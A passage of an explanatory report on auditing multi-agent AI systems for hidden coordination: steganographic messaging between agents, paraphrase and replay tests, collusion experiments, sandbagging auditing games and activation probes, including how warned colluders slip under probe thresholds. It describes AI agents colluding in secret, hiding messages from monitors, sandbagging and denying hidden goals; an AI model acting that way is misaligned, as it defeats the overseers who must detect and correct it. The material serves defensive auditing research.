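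The argument about consciousness is contested, but its point also holds for software. Suppose the negotiator and the orderer exchange messages, each acting three times before they settle on an order. An engineer could replace them with a chain of six programs that each carry out one step and pass the result to the next. The same requests would lead to the same orders, but an auditor who looked at the connections would find two programs in a loop in the original system and six programs with no loop in the replacement.

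Tests that depend on internal connections can therefore give different answers before and after such a change. These include the leakage test, measures of synergy between programs' internal states, and any rule that treats a feedback loop as a sign of unity. Kenton and colleagues' method can also give a different answer if the auditor includes internal messages among the variables, as the actor-critic example shows. Its answer stays the same if the auditor uses only the requests, the final orders and their consequences, because both versions respond the same way when the pump maker stops earning money. The change also doesn't affect measurements of how much the company loses on its orders.

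Internal tests are still useful for finding out which program to switch off, but the auditor has to repeat them whenever someone rebuilds the system.

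## Testing for hidden messages between components

Programs that work toward one goal usually have to communicate, so an auditor can also look for evidence of coordination in their messages. Suppose the negotiator sends the reviewer a short note with every order. The notes look like ordinary remarks about price and delivery, but the reviewer approves any order whose note ends in "Regards" and checks only the rest. This is steganography, and an auditor who reads the notes for their content will miss it.

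### The prisoners' problem

In the standard illustration, which dates from the 1980s, Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. A warden reads everything they write to each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. They succeed if Alice can get information to Bob without making the warden suspicious. In an agency audit, the auditor is the warden and two of the programs are the prisoners.

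Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, which first appeared in a shorter version in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C be the distribution of Alice's innocent messages, and P_S the distribution of her messages when they hide something. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. The difficulty of this depends on the relative entropy,

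D = Σ P_C(m) · log₂ [ P_C(m) / P_S(m) ],

where the sum runs over all possible messages m. D is zero if the two distributions are identical, and Cachin calls a hiding method perfectly secure in that case, because the warden can do no better than guess. If D is above zero, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will still miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D). For D = 0.1 bits, that is 93% of the time.

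More messages make a code easier to detect if D is above zero. Suppose honest notes end in "Regards" half the time and coded notes do so 60% of the time. D is then about 0.03 bits per note, and an auditor who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 150 notes for an 80% chance of noticing the difference. But if coded notes also end in "Regards" half the time, in no particular order, counting endings will never reveal the code.

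Cachin warns that the measure is only as good as the warden's idea of an innocent message. A message encrypted with a one-time pad (a random key that the prisoners use once) looks like random bits, so it is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send each other random bits, though no real warden would let them. A company can likewise ask why its programs need to exchange messages in which a secret would be easy to hide.

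### When secrecy pays

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gave the first formal account of AI agents in the prisoners' position. In secret collusion, agents coordinate in violation of the system designer's rules and use steganography to make their communication look innocent. A passive monitor can only observe the agents' messages and may also see their internal states. An active monitor can insert its own messages and may also be able to change those states.

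The account includes a simple model of when agents have a reason to hide their coordination. An agent's objective has two parts, its main goal and a penalty for breaking the rules. Collusion serves the main goal equally well whether or not it is secret, but only open collusion is penalised. For example, if honest work earns 6 points, collusion earns 10 and the penalty is 20, then secret collusion scores 10 and open collusion scores −10. Training that rewards higher scores can produce secret collusion by itself, without any agent intending to deceive anyone.

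The model assumes that nobody catches secret collusion. In this example, a test that caught it more than one time in five would make honest work the better choice, since 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6. So an imperfect test can be worth running, at least on agents that respond to penalties.

As Motwani and colleagues point out, the sender and receiver of a hidden message must also agree on a code without discussing it in front of the monitor. They may rely on information they already share, or each may independently make the same obvious choice. The agreement has to be stored somewhere, whether in the programs' instructions, their memories or the weights of a shared model. An auditor who cannot find the code in the messages can still search those places for the agreement.

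### What reading the messages can certify

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an auditor could learn from messages alone under the best possible conditions. It considers an AI assistant that can read a user's private records and passes routine tasks to another agent in the cloud. The paper assumes that the auditor knows how common each kind of record is, how an honest assistant would write, and exactly how often the real assistant sends each message, but not which record lay behind which message.

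That gap in the auditor's knowledge is enough to leave the answer open. If S is the private information and Z the message, then for a single message

0 ≤ I(S ; Z) ≤ G,

where G depends only on how common each record and each message is. Every value in the range fits what the auditor sees. Suppose the private information is one fair yes or no, and the assistant has two possible messages, one of which it sends two-thirds of the time. G is then 0.459 bits. The auditor cannot tell whether the messages reveal nothing about the private answer or almost half a bit.

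Good performance on the task doesn't rule out hidden messages either. In the paper's main example, a sender reads an incident report and tells a receiver which of 16 routes the incident should take. The report also contains a private yes-or-no answer that the receiver doesn't need. Two senders both name the correct route every time and add a 0 or a 1 to the message. The honest sender chooses this digit at random, while the other uses it to pass on the private answer.

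The honest sender's messages carry 4 bits about the report, which is enough to name one of 16 equally likely routes. The other sender's messages carry 5 bits about the report. Both senders send each possible message equally often, and the receiver responds in the same way to both. Even an auditor who knows the correct route for every incident cannot tell the two senders apart.

Pandey and colleagues also prove exactly when an audit of this kind does settle the leakage. Let R be the part of the private information that the task requires, and N the rest. Suppose the auditor knows how often each message goes with each value of R. This fixes the total leakage if and only if, for every value of R, at least one of two conditions holds:

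- N has only one possible value.
- The authorised message has only one possible value.

So the sender must either have nothing else to reveal or have no choice about what to write. Neither is true in the example, where the private answer can be yes or no and the extra digit can be 0 or 1. The purchasing programs also fail both conditions, because the negotiator knows many things besides the order and could word its note in many ways.

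The auditor can do much better with access to some of the private answers. If the two senders are equally likely, the auditor can identify the right one 75% of the time from a single message and its true private answer. Over ten messages, the honest sender's digits would all match the private answers only about once in a thousand times. But the auditor has to know which fact to compare with the messages. And if the sender and receiver share a secret key, even a complete set of matched records and messages can look innocent.

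Auditors should also compare messages with one another. Over many days, two yes-or-no messages can each be "yes" half the time and still always match. An auditor who studied each message separately would not notice this.

Pandey and colleagues tested these limits with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that wrote routing messages for made-up incidents. A tampered version conveyed a private yes or no correctly in all 8,192 test rounds. It routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest version. Monitors that checked for unusual structure, characters or wording had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50, no better than guessing. A monitor designed with knowledge of how the tampering worked had an AUROC of 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on batches of 16. At its chosen threshold, it caught 56% of the tampered batches and flagged about 2% of the honest ones.

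Another tampered version kept the distribution of messages almost unchanged. It still conveyed the private answer correctly 97.7% of the time, but the AUROC of the same well-informed monitor fell to 0.540 on batches of 16. Only a monitor that knew the code and the true private answers could detect the tampering.

However, private information in a message isn't proof of a code. The honest model had instructions not to mention certain administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages included at least one of them. An auditor who finds such a detail may be looking at a program that failed to follow its instructions.

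### Taking away the choice of words

Based on its condition, the same paper proposes leaving the sender no choice about what to write. A trusted program reads each message, works out which route it names, and forwards a standard string for that route, or the word REJECT if it can't find a valid one. In all 57,344 comparisons, the receiver made the same decision from the standard string as from the original message. The tampered sender's code stopped working, and a reader using it got the private answer right 49.95% of the time.

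The protection does not depend on which code the sender uses. If yes and no are equally likely for every route, the information about the private answer that remains in a standard message is at most

2 × (share of incidents that the sender routes incorrectly).

The tampered sender got 115 of 8,192 incidents wrong, or 1.4%, so the leak on this test distribution fell from 1 bit to at most 0.028 bits. A standard message that names the correct route carries no information beyond the route. To leak more, a sender would have to make more mistakes, which the company could notice. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

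A thousand messages, each with a new private answer behind it, could still reveal up to 28 bits in total. Pandey and colleagues also exclude receivers that need free text, such as a reviewer that has to read the negotiator's reasons for choosing a supplier.

The limit also assumes that each case has one correct answer, but a purchasing decision may have several. If three suppliers are equally acceptable, the negotiator can encode a message in its choice without making a mistake. The company could use a fixed format for part numbers, quantities and delivery addresses, and have a separate rule break ties between suppliers. It would need other tests for any remaining free text.

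### Comparing an informed reader with an uninformed one

One way to test free text is to measure how useful it is to different readers. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, developed this approach because Cachin's measure requires a known distribution of innocent messages, and nobody has one for the reasoning of language models. They compare a Receiver, which may know a code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both do a task that the auditor has chosen, with and without the message. For each reader, the usable information is

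I = (score with the message) − (score without it).

The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

gap = I_Receiver − I_Sentinel.

Dividing the gap by I_Receiver gives the share of the message's value to the Receiver that the Sentinel cannot get. Suppose the auditor asks the reviewer (the Receiver) and an outside model (the Sentinel) whether each order is overpriced. Without the negotiator's note, both are right half the time. With it, the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the outside model 60%. The gap is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points, so the outside model misses 30/40, or three-quarters, of the note's value to the reviewer.

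In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to keep track of a series of coin flips while reasoning in code words, such as "Sun" for heads. Each model was both the sender and the Receiver, because it read its own reasoning. For the model with the largest code, which had four words, this reasoning raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. A Sentinel that could decode none of the words missed 92% of this benefit, and one that could decode two of them missed 29%. When the Sentinel was an identical model, it missed almost none.

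The measure detects private codes, but not hints that any capable reader would understand. In another experiment, a model wrote summaries of loan applications and learned to signal the decision through a positive or negative tone. An untrained model that read the summaries predicted the decision as accurately as the trained model, about 88% of the time, so the trained model had no advantage.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Sentinel. A less capable Sentinel may get less out of a plain message, which would make the message look coded. An auditor should use several Sentinels and let them reason at length, since longer reasoning helped them work out the code words and reduced the gap. At least one should come from a different model family. When a version of GPT-4.1 wrote in a cipher, Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than Sentinels based on GPT-5, perhaps because related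 models behave similarly. Five purchasing programs that run on one model could likewise understand each other's messages better than an outsider could, and a Sentinel that runs on the same model might not detect that advantage.

The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers alone. The gap was almost zero when readers had to predict the answer, because the numbers were enough. It rose sharply when they had to say whether the text showed awareness of being in a test. Similarly, an auditor who asks the reviewer only about prices could miss a code about delivery dates. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks that covers the specific harms the auditor is worried about.

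The auditor must also be able to replay messages to both readers and score their responses safely, and a hidden message must have its effect during the test. A program that stored an instruction and acted on it next quarter would show no gap. A program that recognised the test could also avoid showing a gap by deliberately doing badly, but it would have to do about as badly as the Sentinel, and the auditor can keep the Sentinel's identity secret.

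### Rewording a message to see who reacts

A steganographic gap shows that a program can read a code, but the program may never act on it. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether it does. The auditor rewords a message without changing its meaning and replays it to the program that received the original. The program's behaviour should change if it was responding to a code in the wording, but stay much the same if it was responding to the meaning. An outsider receives the same two versions for comparison.

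For a listener L, let p be the distribution of its actions after the original message and q the distribution after the reworded one. The difference between them is the total variation distance,

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Averaging this over many messages gives the listener's sensitivity to wording, PL(L). The test score is

PoPLi = PL(partner) − PL(outsider).

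If the reviewer approves 90% of orders after the original notes and 40% after the reworded ones, its distance is 0.5. If an outsider in the reviewer's position approves 60% in both cases, the outsider's distance is 0 and the score is 0.5. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so Denamganaï also replays the original message twice and subtracts the difference between those two sets of answers.

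The experiment simulated a market with three sellers, who valued each lot at 80, and three buyers, who valued it at 100. They traded for ten hours, and each seller could send the other sellers one message an hour. All of them ran on DeepSeek v4-flash, but one seller's messages came from a script of short remarks. In the markets with a code, a remark beginning with S meant that a partner should keep its price, and one beginning with L meant that it should lower the price. The outsider was a fresh copy of the partner's model that had the same role and public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.

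Each of the five conditions had ten markets. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | PoPLi (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
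| Joint reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from different hours of the same ten markets. PoPLi was between 0.48 and 0.59 with a code and near zero or slightly negative without one. The outsider responded slightly to openly stated intentions, so it wasn't ignoring the messages, but there was still no sign of a code in that condition.

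The message reader could not separate the conditions. It flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion, because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When it read only the scripted seller's messages, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

PoPLi is useful for an agency audit because it identifies which listener acts on the code. Five purchasing programs have 20 possible pairs of a sender and a listener, because each can send messages to the other four. Denamganaï used 1,840 replayed answers for each comparison, so testing all 20 pairs would take about 37,000. With 20 tests, some results could be positive by chance, so the auditor should repeat any positive result on fresh records.

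The rewording test cannot detect a code that depends on which facts a message includes. If the negotiator mentions a delivery date whenever it wants an order approved, a faithful rewording will still mention the date. Motwani and colleagues had already shown that paraphrasing cannot remove such information. The steganographic gap may detect this kind of code, because that test does not change the message.

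PoPLi also cannot find coordination that needs no messages. In one condition, two sellers had a reason to collude because they shared a reward, but their messages were neutral and the score was near zero. To find that kind of coordination, the auditor has to change the reward, as in the test that redirects the pump maker's income.

Agents that expect the test could authenticate their messages and so recognise an altered one, which Denamganaï acknowledges would defeat the test. The auditor can check whether a program behaves normally during replays by replaying unchanged messages and comparing its answers with its original actions. In the experiment, the partner's most common answer to an unchanged message matched its original action in 84% of cases in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. A program whose replayed answers regularly differ from its records needs a closer look, whatever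 its score.

Other gaps are easier to repair. An outsider that runs on the same model might share a convention stored in the model's weights, so the auditor should add an outsider that runs on another provider's model. Denamganaï also reworded only the latest message, which would miss an instruction in an earlier one. If several programs each send part of an instruction and the receiver needs only some of the parts, as in Shamir's secret sharing, rewording one part may not stop the instruction from getting through. The auditor can cover both cases by rewording the whole message history.

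The positive results come from an easy case. In one kind of market, one model followed instructions to use a code based on a first letter, which rewording almost always changed. These results don't show how well the test would find a code that two programs had developed by themselves.

### Changing the reward, the partner or the memory

If an auditor finds that two programs coordinate, the next step is to find out what sustains the coordination. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saved the histories of agents that had begun to collude, restarted the agents from the same point, and changed one thing at a time. The collusion was visible in the agents' decisions, but an auditor could make the same changes to programs that use a hidden code.

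Two agents checked each other's work on code. A rule let an agent accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were far too long to fit in the agents' messages, so the only way to obey was to reject everything. The agents earned 10 points for each correct verdict, and accepting usually earned them. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted anyway, and began the experiments after a pair had done so twice. The study used 45 saved histories, 15 for each of three models, and 1,325 runs. The table gives the share of later rounds that were collusive.

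| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the programs stop coordinating when the reward is removed, the reward was probably sustaining their coordination. In this experiment, most pairs kept colluding without it, although pairs that had never received a reward never colluded. The reward had started the collusion but was no longer needed to maintain it in those pairs. This complicates the test in which an auditor redirects the pump maker's income. If the purchasing programs keep buying the same pumps, the income may still be the reason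 they started.

Penalties had mixed effects too. Deducting 10 points for each improper acceptance, without explanation, left collusion rates at 66%, 100% and 98% for the three models, in the order of the table. When a message also explained the violation, the rates were 19%, 82% and 86%. The simple assumption that agents stop colluding once the expected penalty is high enough would therefore poorly predict the behavior of at least two of these models.

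Fixing the rule worked much better. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs and gave one of them faulty work to submit. Its partner accepted the work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. The agents had been getting around a rule they couldn't follow, and weren't generally trying to approve bad work. A company whose reviewers approve orders without the required documents should first check whether the reviewers receive them.

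Replacing one agent in a pair shows whether their coordination depends on something only the original two shared. Cahyono replaced one agent with a fresh copy of the same model, without the old agent's memory. With the reward stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts. Its habit therefore did not depend on its old partner. With a private code, by contrast, the remaining agent would keep sending or looking for signals, and the new agent would not respond to them.

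If coordination returns only after several rounds, the incentive is probably rebuilding it. With the reward still in place, collusion formed again within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it was 13 of 15 compared with 4 of 15, while DeepSeek pairs colluded every time in both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs that brought in a different model. A company that replaced one suspect program with another vendor's product but left the incentive in place could soon have the same problem.

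Wiping the memory shows whether the agreement is stored there. Once the reward had stopped, a full wipe ended collusion in every history, but a partial wipe often didn't. Deleting past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting the agents' private reflections left it at 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 90% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek. An auditor should therefore wipe everything the programs can read from earlier work, including shared files. The auditor should copy it first, because it may contain the agreement itself.

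These rates come from one game, in which the agents kept a full transcript of everything they did. Agents that store only summaries may behave differently. Cahyono also studied only pairs that had begun to collude within ten rounds, so the rates may overstate how long collusion lasts in general.

If two purchasing programs still coordinate after the auditor has stopped the reward and wiped every memory, the cause must be something that neither change affected. The most likely causes are the programs' instructions, the weights of a shared model, or an outside controller. The auditor can restore the original setup, give one program new instructions for the same task, and test again. If the coordination continues, the auditor can replace that program's model with one from another family. If the coordination then stops, the two programs probably relied on something in their shared weights. If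 it still continues, the auditor should look for a controller that sends orders to both.

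## Testing the audit against systems built to mislead it

Before a company relies on any of these tests, it needs to know how often they fail. Developers usually measure this by running a test on a fixed set of examples. The score can be a fair guide to how well the test detects ties that arise by accident, because those ties don't depend on the test, but it is unreliable when an operator or a system learns how the test works and changes in response.

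Studies of other safeguards show how much worse a defence can do once attackers adapt to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Some defences that did well against a fixed list of attacks let through up to 50% once the attacker could adjust to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested filters against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model break its rules. A filter that stopped almost every fixed attack failed about one time in three against an attacker who adapted. In both studies, the defences did worse because the attacker learned from every attempt while the defence stayed the same. An agency audit faces the same problem, though the percentages don't carry over to it because neither study counted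 agents.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) sets a stricter rule for such tests, requiring every number to come from an adversary who knows the defence it faces and any exception to be labelled. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a case study of how the choice of attacks alone can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

A test also needs cases with known answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Agency audits have the same problem. There seems to be no collection of commercial systems whose true number of agents is known, so someone has to build systems to use as test cases.

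### What auditing games have found

In an auditing game, a red team builds a system with a hidden property, and other teams try to find the property without knowing how the red team did it. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a language model that its red team had trained to pursue a hidden objective and not to reveal it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, says that several teams found the objective. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that had no access to the data failed. An auditor whose client bought its programs from outside vendors would often lack that access too.

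*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models that the auditors could wrongly accuse, which the 2025 game did not include. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the three innocent models had harmless odd habits that might look suspicious. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each innocent model, with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

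The red team had to follow rules that ensured its models were labeled correctly. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task when given a secret password, which proved that it had the ability it was hiding. Innocent models could not score more than 5 points below the models they came from.

In an easy practice game, the auditors' methods mostly worked, though they missed one sandbagger. In the real game, after up to 160 hours of work, they classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three innocent models, and the only model they said should be deployed was a sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than random guessing. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too.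 The auditors ran out of time before they could try it on every model. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate error rates.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran more trials by automating the auditor. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it, then had an AI investigator examine each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using ordinary chat, the investigator included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. A trial that plants every hidden tie in the same way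 could make an audit look much better or much worse than it is. Because every AuditBench model had a hidden behaviour, the benchmark cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

### A trial for an agency audit

The same design can test an agency audit. The opposing team builds many sets of five purchasing programs. In some sets, the orderer and the reviewer secretly serve the pump maker. In others, all five programs do, and in the rest, none do. A referee keeps a record of the true groupings, and the auditors don't know which sets have hidden ties or how many do.

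The referee also has to check that each planted tie is real. In a private copy, the referee can change the hidden goal and confirm that the programs in the planted group change their orders while the others do not. Without this check, the opposing team could win by submitting programs that no longer act together, leaving the auditors nothing to find.

The innocent systems should include the look-alikes that fool the tests described so far:

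- programs that run on the same model but have separate goals
- programs that react to the same price feed
- programs that openly coordinate on honest work
- programs that someone has asked to collude and that have refused.

Before the trial, the auditors set their alarm threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, such as 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, they need to test about 300 innocent systems and get no alarms. Taylor and colleagues' auditors had 32 hours per model in the main phase. At that pace, one person would need more than five working years to examine 300 systems by hand, so the error rates will have to come from automated tests, and human auditors can examine a small sample.

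An agency audit also has to name the right group of programs. A simple score is the number of programs in both the named group and the true group, divided by the number in at least one of them. If only the orderer and the reviewer are linked and the audit names those two plus the negotiator, the score is 2/3. An audit that always named all five programs would never miss a linked one, but it would score only 2/5 here.

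### A perfect score for collusion probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, or activations. Probes appeal to auditors because even when two programs write innocent-looking notes, their activations may differ from those of honest programs. Probes also show why a trial needs look-alikes, because researchers have investigated what produced one perfect score.

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tested probes on NARCBench, a benchmark they released in April 2026. In its main setting, four language models form a committee and choose between two options. In half the runs, two of them first agree in private to push for the worse option. The researchers record each agent's activations z and train a probe to find the direction d that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's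 score is its position along that direction, s = z · d. One of their methods ranks the four scores from highest to lowest and computes

½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄).

For scores of 5, 4, 1 and 0, the average of the top two minus the average of the bottom two is 4.5 − 0.5 = 4, which suggests that two agents differ from the other two. For scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the difference is only 1.

Probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 in this setting on all four models tested. Probes trained only on the committees were also tested on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that an AI judge told to look for suspicious behaviour in the same conversations flagged every game, including the honest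 ones.

Rose and colleagues also report weaker results. In six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and trading shares, the best method for one of the models caught 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate. They then tried the probes on agents that had begun to approve each other's unchecked work without being told to collude. The best of five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing.

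### Agents that refused

In the NARCBench committees, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, whatever the agents then decided. Mohsin and Rahman tested this in November 2026 with their own set of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews. Some agents received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided against it, and then refused to take part.

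The published probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The researchers then trained a better probe, with refusers among the innocent examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But it could have done so by detecting the refusal note. When they deleted the instruction, the note and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.80, in repeats with code reviews and with two other models. Some of the drop may have occurred because the probe had never seen this kind of input. However, the probe also flagged 59% of agents that had the instruction but never acted on it, compared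 with 90% of those that did act, which also suggests that it relied partly on text outside the public messages.

Probes for lying in a single model have a similar weakness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that these probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even in passages that made no claim and so could not be lies.

Suppose someone secretly instructs both the orderer and the reviewer at the company with the pumps to favour the pump maker, and the reviewer refuses. The two programs are not acting as one, and the reviewer is the company's best protection. An auditor who trusted the probe might switch the reviewer off. The probe is still useful if the auditor cannot see the programs' instructions, because a secret instruction is worth finding. The auditor should report such an instruction only as one that a program received, and use other tests to find out whether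 the program followed it.

Two more problems inflated the published results. NARCBench scored its main setting after the committee had voted, when the outcome was already in the data. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule that flagged any group with a vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote the rule has no votes to check. AI judges that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when scored before the vote. The test should be scored at that stage, because a company needs its warning before it pays for the pumps. It should also count failed attempts, which made up 588 of the 1,000 attempts in the committee data.

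Comparing probes with monitors that read messages can also be unfair to the monitors. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman's best monitor of public positions caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while their better probe caught 86%. Most of that gap arose because the public record held little evidence, so the gap does not show that text monitors are bad at reading messages.

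### What remains without the instruction

To test whether activations also reflect an agent's decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe to separate those that joined from those that refused. With the instruction deleted, this probe distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe. Activations therefore do reflect the decision, but only weakly. More examples did not improve the probe. Its best version is the detector mentioned at the start, which has a 45% detection rate.

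In another experiment, they trained a collusive goal into the agents' weights and kept every instruction honest. The better of the earlier probes separated these agents from agents with honest training with an AUROC of 0.995. That is encouraging for an auditor who fears that a vendor has trained its model to favor the pump maker. At the old threshold, the probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but it also flagged 21% of groups with honest training and 28% of groups with no extra training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the trained-in goal. The experiment covered only ten scenarios and one round of training, and the probes may have detected some effect of the collusive training other than the goal itself.

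Neither experiment shows that probes can detect ties that develop on their own. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to released records of collusion that had developed this way, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

They also adapted a method for naming the group. NARCBench's formula assumes two colluders and works badly with larger groups. The alternative compares each possible group C with everyone else:

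S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|),

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents in and outside the group. The group with the highest S is the suspect. If the five purchasing programs score 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, S is 4.4 for the first three programs and at most 2.9 for any group of another size. The search is quick because the best group of any given size consists of its top scorers, so five programs require four comparisons. On the committees, this method named the colluders almost perfectly before the vote, but mainly because the agents that had received the instruction stood out.

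Mohsin and Rahman turned these lessons into a list of controls for testing any collusion monitor:

| Control | Problem it exposes |
|---|---|
| Score every attempt, before the outcome is known | The monitor relies on the outcome |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | The monitor detects only that an agent received it |
| Delete the instruction and score again | The monitor relies on the instruction or on a note of refusal |
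| Compare agents that had the same instruction and chose differently | The monitor responds to the instruction and not to the choice |
| Try a simple rule based on message length, order and number | Trivial differences give the answer away |
| Build the best possible reader of the public messages | A lead over text monitors reflects access to more information |
| Train a goal into the weights, with no instruction | The monitor works only on instructed agents |
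| Report detection at 1% and 0.1% false alarms, with enough innocent cases | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm |
| Set the threshold on unfamiliar wordings and new tasks | The promised false-alarm rate does not hold |

The simple rule in the fifth row, which needs no access to the model, separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.54. Most of the controls require few resources, and all except those that concern activations or weights also suit the other tests in an agency audit. For example, the listening test for codes has not yet been tried on programs that have a code available but do not use it.

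### Colluders that know about the probe

All these agents behaved as if they were unmonitored. In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das and colleagues (2026) warned colluders that a probe was monitoring them. Rose and colleagues report that the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but that it could catch far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

The AUROC can stay the same while the alarm misses more colluders if the warning lowers everyone's score. Suppose two colluders score 9 and 8, two honest agents score 3 and 2, and the alarm goes off at 7. If the warning takes 3 points off every score, the colluders score 6 and 5 and the honest agents 0 and −1. Both colluders still score higher than both honest agents, so the AUROC is still 1, but neither colluder sets off the alarm.

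Mohsin and Rahman found much the same in their committees. Their better probe caught 87% of attempts when the agents knew nothing about it, 71% when they were warned about it, and 55% when the colluders were also told to avoid detection. False alarms fell almost to zero, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. To reset it, an auditor needs honest systems that have received the same warning. An auditor who doesn't know what a system has learned about the audit can set one threshold using warned honest systems and another using unwarned ones, then report the results for both.

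These colluders tried to avoid detection only because they were instructed to. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to beat the probe, which would be harder to detect.

### How many alarms are right

Even a monitor that keeps its measured accuracy can produce mostly false alarms if linked systems are rare. Let p be the share of systems with a hidden tie, d the share of those that the test catches, and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are right is

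p · d / [ p · d + (1 − p) · f ].

The probe trained on free choices has d = 45% and f = 1%. If one system in 1,000 has a hidden tie, then 100 of 100,000 systems have one, and the probe catches 45 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 systems without one. Only 45 of its 1,044 alarms, or about 4%, are correct.

A stricter threshold would still leave most alarms false and miss most linked systems. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the same probe caught 24% of attempts, so about 19% of alarms would be right and three in four linked systems would escape. For half the alarms to be right while the probe still caught 45% of attempts, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.045%. Confirming a rate that low would require testing more than 6,000 innocent systems with no false alarms.

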